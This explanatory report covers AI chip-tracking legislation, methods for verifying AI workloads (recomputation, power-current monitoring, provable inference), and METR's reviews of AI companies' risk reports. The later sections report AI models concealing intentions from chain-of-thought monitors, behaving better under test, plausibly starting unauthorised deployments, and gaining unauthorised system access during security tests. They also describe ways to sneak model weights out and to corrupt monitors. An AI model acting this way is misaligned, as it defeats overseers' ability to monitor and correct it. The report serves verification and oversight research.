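The bill has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Bill Huizenga's office, in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. In July, Senate negotiators planned to include it in their defence bill alongside two other measures on chip exports. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed to join the final package. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, negotiators had not yet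 released the final text, so these details could change.

Supporters argue that the technology exists and that only a legal requirement is missing. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites Nvidia's opt-in service as proof and adds that timing can confirm a chip's location without sending any of the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety responds to fears of government surveillance by explaining that companies would hold the location records and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that BIS would have to ask for most of the data before it could calculate an error rate.

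The chip industry has been less consistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's word. Still, Nvidia now requires such software from its own customers, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the software is infeasible.

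The stronger part of the association's complaint is that the idea is "untested", but that supports running a trial at least as much as it supports dropping the bill. The association's members make the chips and could have run a trial at any point since Congress first took up the idea.

Other critics fear that the mechanism would itself cause harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that American government and military computers use the same chips as foreign customers. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature might learn where those chips are, or even disable them. The June text partly addresses this concern by not directing the Secretary to require kill switches or anything that meaningfully undermines the chips' security. But any new software that responds to requests from the internet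 gives attackers something to probe, and a red team could investigate whether the tracking software is safe. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, goes further and considers tracking currently unworkable and likely to do more harm than good.

### A rollout without error rates

Fleet Intelligence runs on chips in working data centres. The November requirement makes its rollout staged, first to volunteers and then to one class of customer. However, Nvidia's announcement gives only the number of chips covered, not error rates like those Google published for website logging.

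The largest gap is in testing for missed violations, because neither Nvidia nor Commerce has announced a plan to plant diverted chips for the tool to find. Nvidia has not announced an outside red team either. Customers can see their own results, and BIS can see what customers produce in an audit, so customers help supply the evidence against themselves. Independent researchers have nothing to examine. Nvidia's engineers could judge the tool's performance very well, but Nvidia earns money from every sale that a suspicious result might stop.

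A proper pilot would not be hard to design. Commerce could buy a few hundred servers through ordinary resellers and have a team move some of them to a friendly country other than the declared one. The team would try the obvious ways to fool the tool, such as unplugging chips, relaying the tool's queries over long distances and answering them with keys extracted from the chips. The staff who read the results would not know which servers had moved. Investigators could also compare the tool's readings with those from the tracking devices they already hide in risky shipments, since the smuggler does not control the location those devices report. Nvidia's visits to customer sites could provide a third comparison at almost no extra cost.

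The same pilot could count false alarms among honest operators. If the law covered a million exported chips and one in a thousand failed to respond properly each month, BIS would have 1,000 leads a month to investigate, most of them dead machines and network faults. The Center for AI Safety already thinks the agency lacks the resources to stop smuggling. An overworked office might start closing such cases without a visit, which would make it hard to distinguish a smuggler who unplugged a few chips at a time from a customer with network faults.

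Commerce could run a small trial without postponing the law. The 210 days before its first report are enough time if it starts buying servers soon after the bill passes, and the results would arrive before it has to publish draft rules.

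## Checking what AI chips are computing

A chip can be where its owner declared and still be running forbidden work. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI development. Most rules on pacing would require a way to check what chips are computing. Engineers are trying three methods: repeating a sample of the declared work, measuring the electric current a chip draws, and producing a mathematical proof of which model generated a reply. Two studies from November 2026 had strong results, but each tested its method on a single chip, run by researchers who had no reason to hide what it was computing.

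### The July 2026 request

The employees published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. In its central sentence, quoted in Willison (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that leads to their successors. The signatories wanted the means to slow this down but were not yet asking for a slowdown.

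The list of signatories grew quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all of them from companies building frontier models. A day later the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, Willison put it at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

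OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company's researchers had helped shape the letter. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he wants government, not any one company, to own the tools and decide whether to use them. For now, private organizations do much of the development work.

"Pacing" could mean several different rules, and each would require different evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by a hardware engineering firm about its own work and that of a startup called Lucid Computing, gives three examples of claims a checker might want to verify:

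- Certain chips are doing only inference (running a finished model, for instance to answer questions) and no training.
- The model running on certain chips is one that has passed agreed safety tests.
- A training run is using the code and data that the parties agreed on.

Some tools could help with all three claims and others with only one. Amodo therefore wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Without that guidance, engineers could spend a year building a good test for a claim that no agreement ends up including.

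### Repeating a sample of the work

Amodo is building what it calls a pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 servers. Network taps record what goes into and out of the servers. A checker can pick some of the recorded requests, run them again on a trusted computer with the declared model, and see whether the replies match those recorded. The pilot includes the replay step that Cankaya and colleagues left to others.

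Replaying a request is hard because the same model can give slightly different numbers when it processes the same input twice. Computers round the result of each calculation to a fixed number of digits, so the order of the calculations affects the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

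Real chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions for each word. They divide each long sum among many small processors, and how they divide it can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling. As a result, an honest operator can't always reproduce its numbers exactly, even with the same model and prompt.

These rounding differences are usually too small to affect the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible token a score and choosing among those with high scores. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change the choice. The rest of the text may then differ, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far. Comparing two complete replies would therefore wrongly flag many honest operators.

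The solution is to check the recorded reply token by token. The trusted computer reads the original prompt and the recorded reply, and calculates at each position how strongly the declared model would have favoured the token that came next. If the operator chose tokens partly at random, as most do, the checker also needs the random numbers the operator used. Amodo's pilot uses one such method, called DiFR, for "divergence from reference". It is normal for the reply to differ from the declared model's choice in a few places where two tokens were nearly tied, but a reply full of tokens that model would hardly ever choose suggests that a different model wrote it. Checking a reply is also faster than generating one, because the computer can process all the recorded tokens together.

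The checker still has to decide how much divergence to accept. Too little tolerance causes false alarms, while too much lets a dishonest operator hide data in its choice of tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues study a related threat in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), where an attacker who controls a server sneaks the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out in ordinary replies. Recomputation can't stop this leak entirely, but it can make it very slow. If a data centre sends out a terabyte of replies a day and recomputation limits hidden data to 0.01% of that, or 100 megabytes, sneaking out a 400-gigabyte model would take about 4,000 days.

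Recomputation also requires somebody to run the operator's secret model on private prompts. A company is unlikely to give either to a foreign government, so both sides must be able to guard the trusted computer. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed such a computer among the components that were still missing. Amodo is also working on measuring power, designing network taps, and finding ways to prove that an operator has erased a computer's memory.

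The Amodo post contains no results from the recomputation pilot and mentions no outside operator whose claims the system would check. So far, the project is closer to a laboratory demonstration than to a pilot, although a full rack is a more realistic setting than a single chip. The key results will be how often the system flags honest work, how small a substitution it can detect, and how much traffic the taps miss.

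Lucid's trial is better designed to find weaknesses. The company has fitted instruments to racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a red team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms. A government pays the red team, which has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. Lucid therefore can't withhold a bad result or narrow the test to protect its product.

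The post gives no findings from this trial either. Even a good result would leave some questions open, because a research cluster probably has fewer commercial secrets than an AI company's data centre, and its operators probably have less reason to resist access. Amodo and Lucid argue in the post for more verification research and would both benefit if governments paid for it, so there is good reason to want the red team's report before accepting the companies' own assessments.

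### Measuring a chip's current

A chip's electricity use provides evidence of what it is computing that doesn't come from the operator's software. Training and inference draw power in different patterns over time, and a sensor on the power cable can detect these patterns without access to any code or data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tested whether such a sensor could detect training that an operator tried to disguise as permitted work.

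Most earlier experiments used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Kimpson cites two from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, which classified workloads with 97% and 98% accuracy. But when the experimenters disguised training in some ways the software had not seen, detection fell as low as 43% in one study and 48% in the other. Gargiulo and Kulp brought it back to at least 98% with a second test. A checker who uses this approach has to anticipate how a violator will disguise training.

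Kimpson did the reverse. He recorded the work an operator had declared and treated anything else as suspicious. He used one H200 chip, which Amodo hosts, and a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and measures changes in the current. Over several days he recorded 23.4 hours while the chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. The check has four steps:

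1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 measurements of its pattern, ignoring the overall size of the current.
2. An algorithm learns from windows of declared work, and then scores new windows by how unlike the declared ones they are.
3. A separate recording of declared work sets the threshold, at a score that only 5% of its windows exceed.
4. When the check runs continuously, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins if three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

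Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training that the algorithm had not seen before, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows under each. He then ran it continuously over a day of recordings that contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. It detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds. All 188 used the same disguise, however, and he measured the results for the other four on recordings made while he was still developing the method.

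The experiment provides little evidence about how often the monitor raises false alarms on a busy chip. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated text for only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, and the monitor raised no alarms during that time. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). With *t* = 0.475, that chance is still 5% when *r* is 6.3, so the experiment can't confidently rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

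More recording would settle this with little effort. By the same formula, about 3,000 hours without an alarm would be good evidence that the rate is below one per thousand hours. A hundred chips could supply those hours in little more than a day, though it would be wiser to spread the recording over several weeks. In one of Kimpson's side experiments, a check based on a few minutes of recording from a single day flagged 29% of honest text generation from other days. Power monitors may have to recalibrate every week, much as nuclear test monitors had to for each new site.

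Kimpson's most useful findings are about the reference, the recordings of declared work that are used to train the algorithm and set its threshold. He deliberately made the reference incomplete to test the effect.

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Detected all 188 episodes | None on text generation, one on idle |
| Text generation only | Alarms were on almost whenever the chip was not generating text, so they carried little information | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
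| Algorithm learns only from text generation, but idle time helps set the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes | None |

Kimpson calls the failure in the second row loud, because constant alarms on an idle chip would alert the checker to a problem. The failure in the third row is silent, because a regulator would have seen no alarms even during training. The algorithm had never learned from idle time and treated it as unusual, which raised the alarm threshold so high that training did not exceed it.

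An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the checker records the reference. In Kimpson's tests, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs when training made up only about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold. The corrupted monitor also raised fewer alarms on honest work, so it would have looked like an improvement.

As with other mechanisms, the remedy is to plant some violations and see whether the monitor catches them. Kimpson found that one ordinary training run was enough to reveal the fault in the monitor in the table's third row, which flagged only 0.17% of that run's windows. But the monitor with the corrupted threshold caught more than 99% of ordinary training and still missed the disguised run, so the planted violations have to be as hard to detect as the ones a real violator would attempt. Inspectors should also watch the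 reference being recorded and make sure the chip is doing nothing else at the time. Kimpson compares this to warhead verification, where inspectors can measure whether a weapon matches a reference weapon but first have to establish that the reference weapon is real.

An alarm from this check means the chip did undeclared work, which may not be training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson proposes that checkers investigate an alarm as nuclear inspectors investigate an anomaly, knowing it may have an innocent explanation. This is reasonable for an operator that declares its work carefully, but a cloud company whose customers change their software every day would struggle to declare it all. Each new kind of work would also need its own recording.

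The experiment's conditions were also very different from those under a treaty. Frontier companies train much larger models across thousands of chips, and Kimpson did not test whether one sensor could monitor several chips. He assumed the operator could not touch the sensor and did not adjust its disguises to fool the detector. He also left out the type of disguise that had worked best against the earlier methods. His results justify a trial on a full rack with a red team, but not yet relying on current measurements to tell whether a state is complying.

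### Proving which model replied

Anthropic's FlashProve uses mathematics to show that a particular model produced a particular reply. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies security risks, developed it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as one possible tool for checking whether companies comply with rules on pacing AI.

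The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that matches only one exact set of model weights. After the model replies to a request, the operator's software reruns the calculation and produces a proof that those weights, given that input, lead to that output. The checker needs only the fingerprint, the input, the output and the proof, and never sees the weights, though the proof does not hide the model's general design. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it.

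FlashProve does not depend on a secret key inside a chip, so the attacks that broke hardware attestation would not let an operator forge a proof. It also does not need a trusted computer that holds the operator's model. These are big advantages over the alternatives for two governments that distrust each other's hardware.

The main disadvantage is the extra chip time. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026) gives the main measurements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much when compared with a server under the heaviest load the researchers tested. One H100 chip handled about 110 tokens per second. The proof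 for a 1,024-token request took up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds.

This is still a large improvement on the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The times are not directly comparable, because the earlier team used a DGX Spark, a much less powerful machine. The gain for the checker may matter more. The earlier proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, as 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese summary of the technical report.

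A company could not afford to prove every reply at 70 to 95 times the normal cost, but a regulator would need only a sample, such as the 3,200 random picks in the network-tap example. Sun reports that FlashProve took 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests. At that speed, one H100 could prove 3,200 requests in a little over eight hours. The operator would have to commit to its records before learning which ones the regulator had picked, and network taps that hash the traffic could ensure this. An operator that had used a different model could not then produce a valid proof.

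The prototype isn't ready for this use. It can handle at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words including the prompt, while companies often give their models entire documents or long programming tasks. The tested version of Maverick also did its arithmetic in whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. Companies generally run their models with rounded decimals, so a proof about the whole-number version might not match the reply a customer received. A company could change how it serves its models, but it would first want to know how that would affect speed and quality.

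The software also needs more scrutiny. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped develop it, and since Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec explains that these proofs cover a slow reference version of the checking program. A faster version, meant for everyday use, agreed with it on every test. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress" and does not promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the working code describe exactly the same system. Somebody still has to compare them by hand, which outsiders can do because the code is public.

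The method itself has two other limits. FlashProve generates its proof after the model replies, so a user could act on a tampered answer before finding out. This delay hardly matters to a regulator auditing last month's records. The second limit is more serious for treaties. A proof shows that a particular inference took place, but, as 孙 notes, it can't rule out that the company was training another model at the same time. A company could supply a proof for every reply it sends to customers and still use other chips for something forbidden.

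A regulator could leave less room for hidden computing by asking for proofs of enough inference to account for nearly all of a data centre's computing power. Current sensors might help by showing whether the chips were busy outside the declared hours. Kimpson writes that he and two colleagues found that power measurements limit hidden computing much more tightly when the checker can also rerun the declared work. Neither method is complete alone, so a pilot should test them together on the same machines.

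Customers may want proof of which model they are using before any regulator does. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes how a service that passes requests to different models could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Independent testers similarly can't tell whether the model they examined is the one the public later uses. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of an AI verification workshop, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Commercial use would test the technology for a long time with modest stakes, but, as with Intel's hardware, it might not reveal a serious flaw.

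### Whether to verify inference first

FlashProve and Amodo's pilot both check inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in making this the field's priority. Inference-only verification would show that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support an international pause on all training. Training verification would let some training continue and check that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a cap on computation. Plan A, the strategy in *AI 2040*, would begin with inference only and add verified training later.

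There are strong technical reasons for that order. During inference the model's weights stay fixed, so a checker can repeat any single request without repeating the others. During training each step changes the weights, so the checker has to start from a saved copy of the model, repeat many steps in the right order with the right data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Rounding differences from each step carry over into the next. A large training run also uses thousands of chips together, and repeating even a short stretch could require a substantial cluster.

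Inference-only rules might also be quick to enforce. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes measures that would make training impractical without examining the training itself. One is to wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, so a newly trained model would be erased before anyone could copy it to the machines that serve users. Another is to recompute enough of the output to keep hidden data below 0.01%. The post estimates that such measures would take about a year to put in place, and that developers would need at least another year to find training methods that get around them. Governments could use that year to improve their tools.

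Both estimates are guesses, and the second assumes that AI does not rapidly speed up research, which the signatories of the July request worried it might. The only available test of memory wiping is also discouraging. Amodo's first attempt to provably wipe a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Engineers could avoid much of the problem by keeping large storage drives outside the racks, so that inspectors have less memory to wipe. But a day is much longer than a few minutes, and nobody would have known the size of that gap without running the test.

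Starting with the easier task could also make an agreement cheaper. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who describes himself as a non-expert, writes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Countries that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Inference verification would let them switch the data centres back on to serve customers. Governments would presumably find it much easier to accept a pause that didn't close a large industry.

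Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she does not dispute that it is useful or want the field to turn all its effort to verifying training instead. If the only working tools are ones that verify a complete halt to training, negotiators will have little choice but to propose one. A government willing to accept a limit on the size of training runs might refuse to stop them altogether, and there would be no tested way to verify the limit.

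The line between inference and training is also blurry. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so a company could generate them on monitored chips with an approved model and use them for training elsewhere. The proposal to reduce hidden data to below 0.01% is meant to stop companies from smuggling such attempts out, but it wouldn't stop them from sending the attempts openly as ordinary replies.

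Inference-only verification could also fail to serve the purpose of pacing because an approved model running on approved chips can still write code and design experiments for its successor. A pause on training would delay the successor, but the company could have years of research ready when the pause ended. If governments want to slow automated AI development, they may need to know both which models are running and what those models are working on.

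The dispute resembles the one over CORRTEX, which worked but could not verify the complete nuclear test ban its critics wanted. The case for starting with inference verification is stronger than it was for CORRTEX, because the network taps, guarded computers and power sensors it requires would also be useful for checking training. FlashProve's software, however, proves only inference.

Testing inference first therefore makes sense as long as somebody also begins small trials on training. Amodo's rack of H200 servers would be enough for one such trial. An operator could train a small model, save copies along the way and let a checker repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training, while a red team altered the data or code in some of them. The trial would show how much rounding changes the results when unaltered training is repeated, and whether the effect of a forbidden change can be small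 enough to be mistaken for rounding.

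## Outside review of AI companies' safety claims

Replaying a computation can show which model a company ran, but not whether the model is safe. AI companies make the case for safety in risk reports, which draw on internal tests, staff surveys and records that outsiders can't normally see. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in early 2026 it ran a pilot with four companies. Its reviewers have found real mistakes, and Anthropic now lets some of them work inside the company with access close to an employee's. But when METR published its deepest study of Anthropic in November 2026, the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, so auditors have little more than a year to learn from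 these voluntary reviews.

### The first review, October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, written in summer 2025, assessed whether the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might take harmful actions on their own initiative that helped cause a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't dependably hide its actions during them, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals. They concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

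METR spent about ten weeks checking this argument. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a critique by another group inside Anthropic, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling on how autonomous Opus 4 was. It also sent Anthropic a list of the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one.

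One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the notes a model writes for itself as it works through a task. Companies read these notes for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that Opus 4's training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its notes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

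METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistency. This is very weak evidence, because if one in ten of the relevant employees could have contradicted an answer, a single interview with a candid employee chosen at random would reveal the problem only 10% of the time. Revealing it 90% of the time would take 22 interviews, since 1 − 0.9^22 is about 0.90. Volunteers are also not a random sample. Separately, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

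Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication. METR understood that the company would check only for leaked secrets, and Anthropic changed nothing. Anthropic had also asked METR to comment on the passages it was cutting from its own report. These cuts were fairly small, and Anthropic marked where each one occurred. METR thought they were justified, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the missing material.

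METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of METR's review had raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report, and the final review raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, a few of them new. The main remaining disagreement was whether a model needs to reason in words to conceal a bad motive. METR thought that concealment could become a habit, so nothing suspicious would appear in the model's written reasoning.

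METR was also unimpressed by an exercise in which auditors had found planted misbehaviour in a specially trained model. The planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was little evidence that the auditors would catch rare or subtle ones. Kimpson's current sensor similarly detected ordinary training but missed the disguised run. METR recommended testing Anthropic's own monitoring against planted or known incidents. It also acknowledged at the time that its review methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them.

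### Tougher findings in spring 2026

The next reviews were more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviewers again saw the full text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

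In May METR reviewed the part of another Anthropic risk report on automated research, the possibility that AI takes over the work of developing AI or other technologies. This time METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

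METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by then it had its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The company's conclusion was probably right even though its evidence was inadequate. A pass-or-fail audit could easily hide such a problem, because it would show only whether the reviewer agreed with the conclusion.

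According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR an internal critique, some results from its monitoring for faster research, and the survey questions for this review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this material from the public, though it had made such an assessment in 2025.

METR did improve another part of its procedure. In 2025 it had published its opinion of the last of several drafts, after Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. In both spring reviews it published one opinion on the report as first received and another on the corrected version, and advised readers to use the first. This preserves a record of the mistakes a company makes before correction, which a regulator would need when deciding how much to trust unaudited reports.

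All three reviews came out after Anthropic had released the models they covered. They led the company to change what it wrote, but its decision to release the models didn't depend on them, so they were a form of shadow running. Even the harsh verdict in May did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

### A pilot with four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This was more ambitious than reviewing what a company chose to write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment as a pilot, and METR intends the process to be repeatable.

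Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the unedited chain of thought. Each company also shared private information about the model's capabilities, how company staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. Each company then decided which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

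METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them highly robust. In a separate exercise, described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and it criticised three of the pilot's terms.

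Any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked METR's findings, the public report would have looked the same. Readers therefore can't infer anything from a company's absence from the report, though the option to leave silently may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in something new.

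Companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR marked a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were cut without a note. In this respect the pilot was worse than the 2025 review, where every cut to Anthropic's report was visible.

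The third problem was METR's own restraint. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it rarely contested their cuts. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader who commented on METR's summary thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and its decision to publish these admissions suggests it wasn't trying to mislead people. But a regulator or a customer would want the comparison that METR avoided, and would have no way to reconstruct it.

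### Evaluators inside the building

Outside reviewers usually test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model and how its staff respond to warnings, which tests of the model itself can't measure. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It would benefit from this change because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is still sound.

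In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of embedded evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei calls this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks, and commits Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors follow.

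Anthropic also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That could mean anything from a few days of testing to evaluators working permanently in a company's offices, so the pledge's value will depend on the terms each company and its evaluator agree on.

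Anthropic is paying the first embedded evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture. On 18 September it announced that Accenture would look for weaknesses in its newest models, assess whether they behaved as intended and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that a shared fund or government should pay for such work, and said that it was paying directly because neither source of funding existed yet.

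Four weeks later Anthropic listed independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, explaining that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to fit that description. The firm may still do good technical work, since its engineers know Anthropic's products well and a billion dollars pays for a lot of testing. But if it wrote a critical report, it could lose both a large contract and a good relationship with a supplier. METR doesn't risk losing income this way because it refuses payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models.

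On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, on company computers and in company offices. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, though according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, an AI company that is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic, said that access was not enough without expertise and tests that others could repeat.

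Preparing to share transcripts with outside reviewers had already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that Anthropic believed were cut off from the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

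Symantec's first investigation of its unauthorised certificates was also badly incomplete, and Google exposed the gap by reading public logs. Here, Anthropic's staff rather than METR found the missing transcripts, because they had to put together a complete set for someone else. Outside review has this benefit only when the company makes an honest effort to complete the set.

### The November assessment

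On 20 October METR published one more review under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

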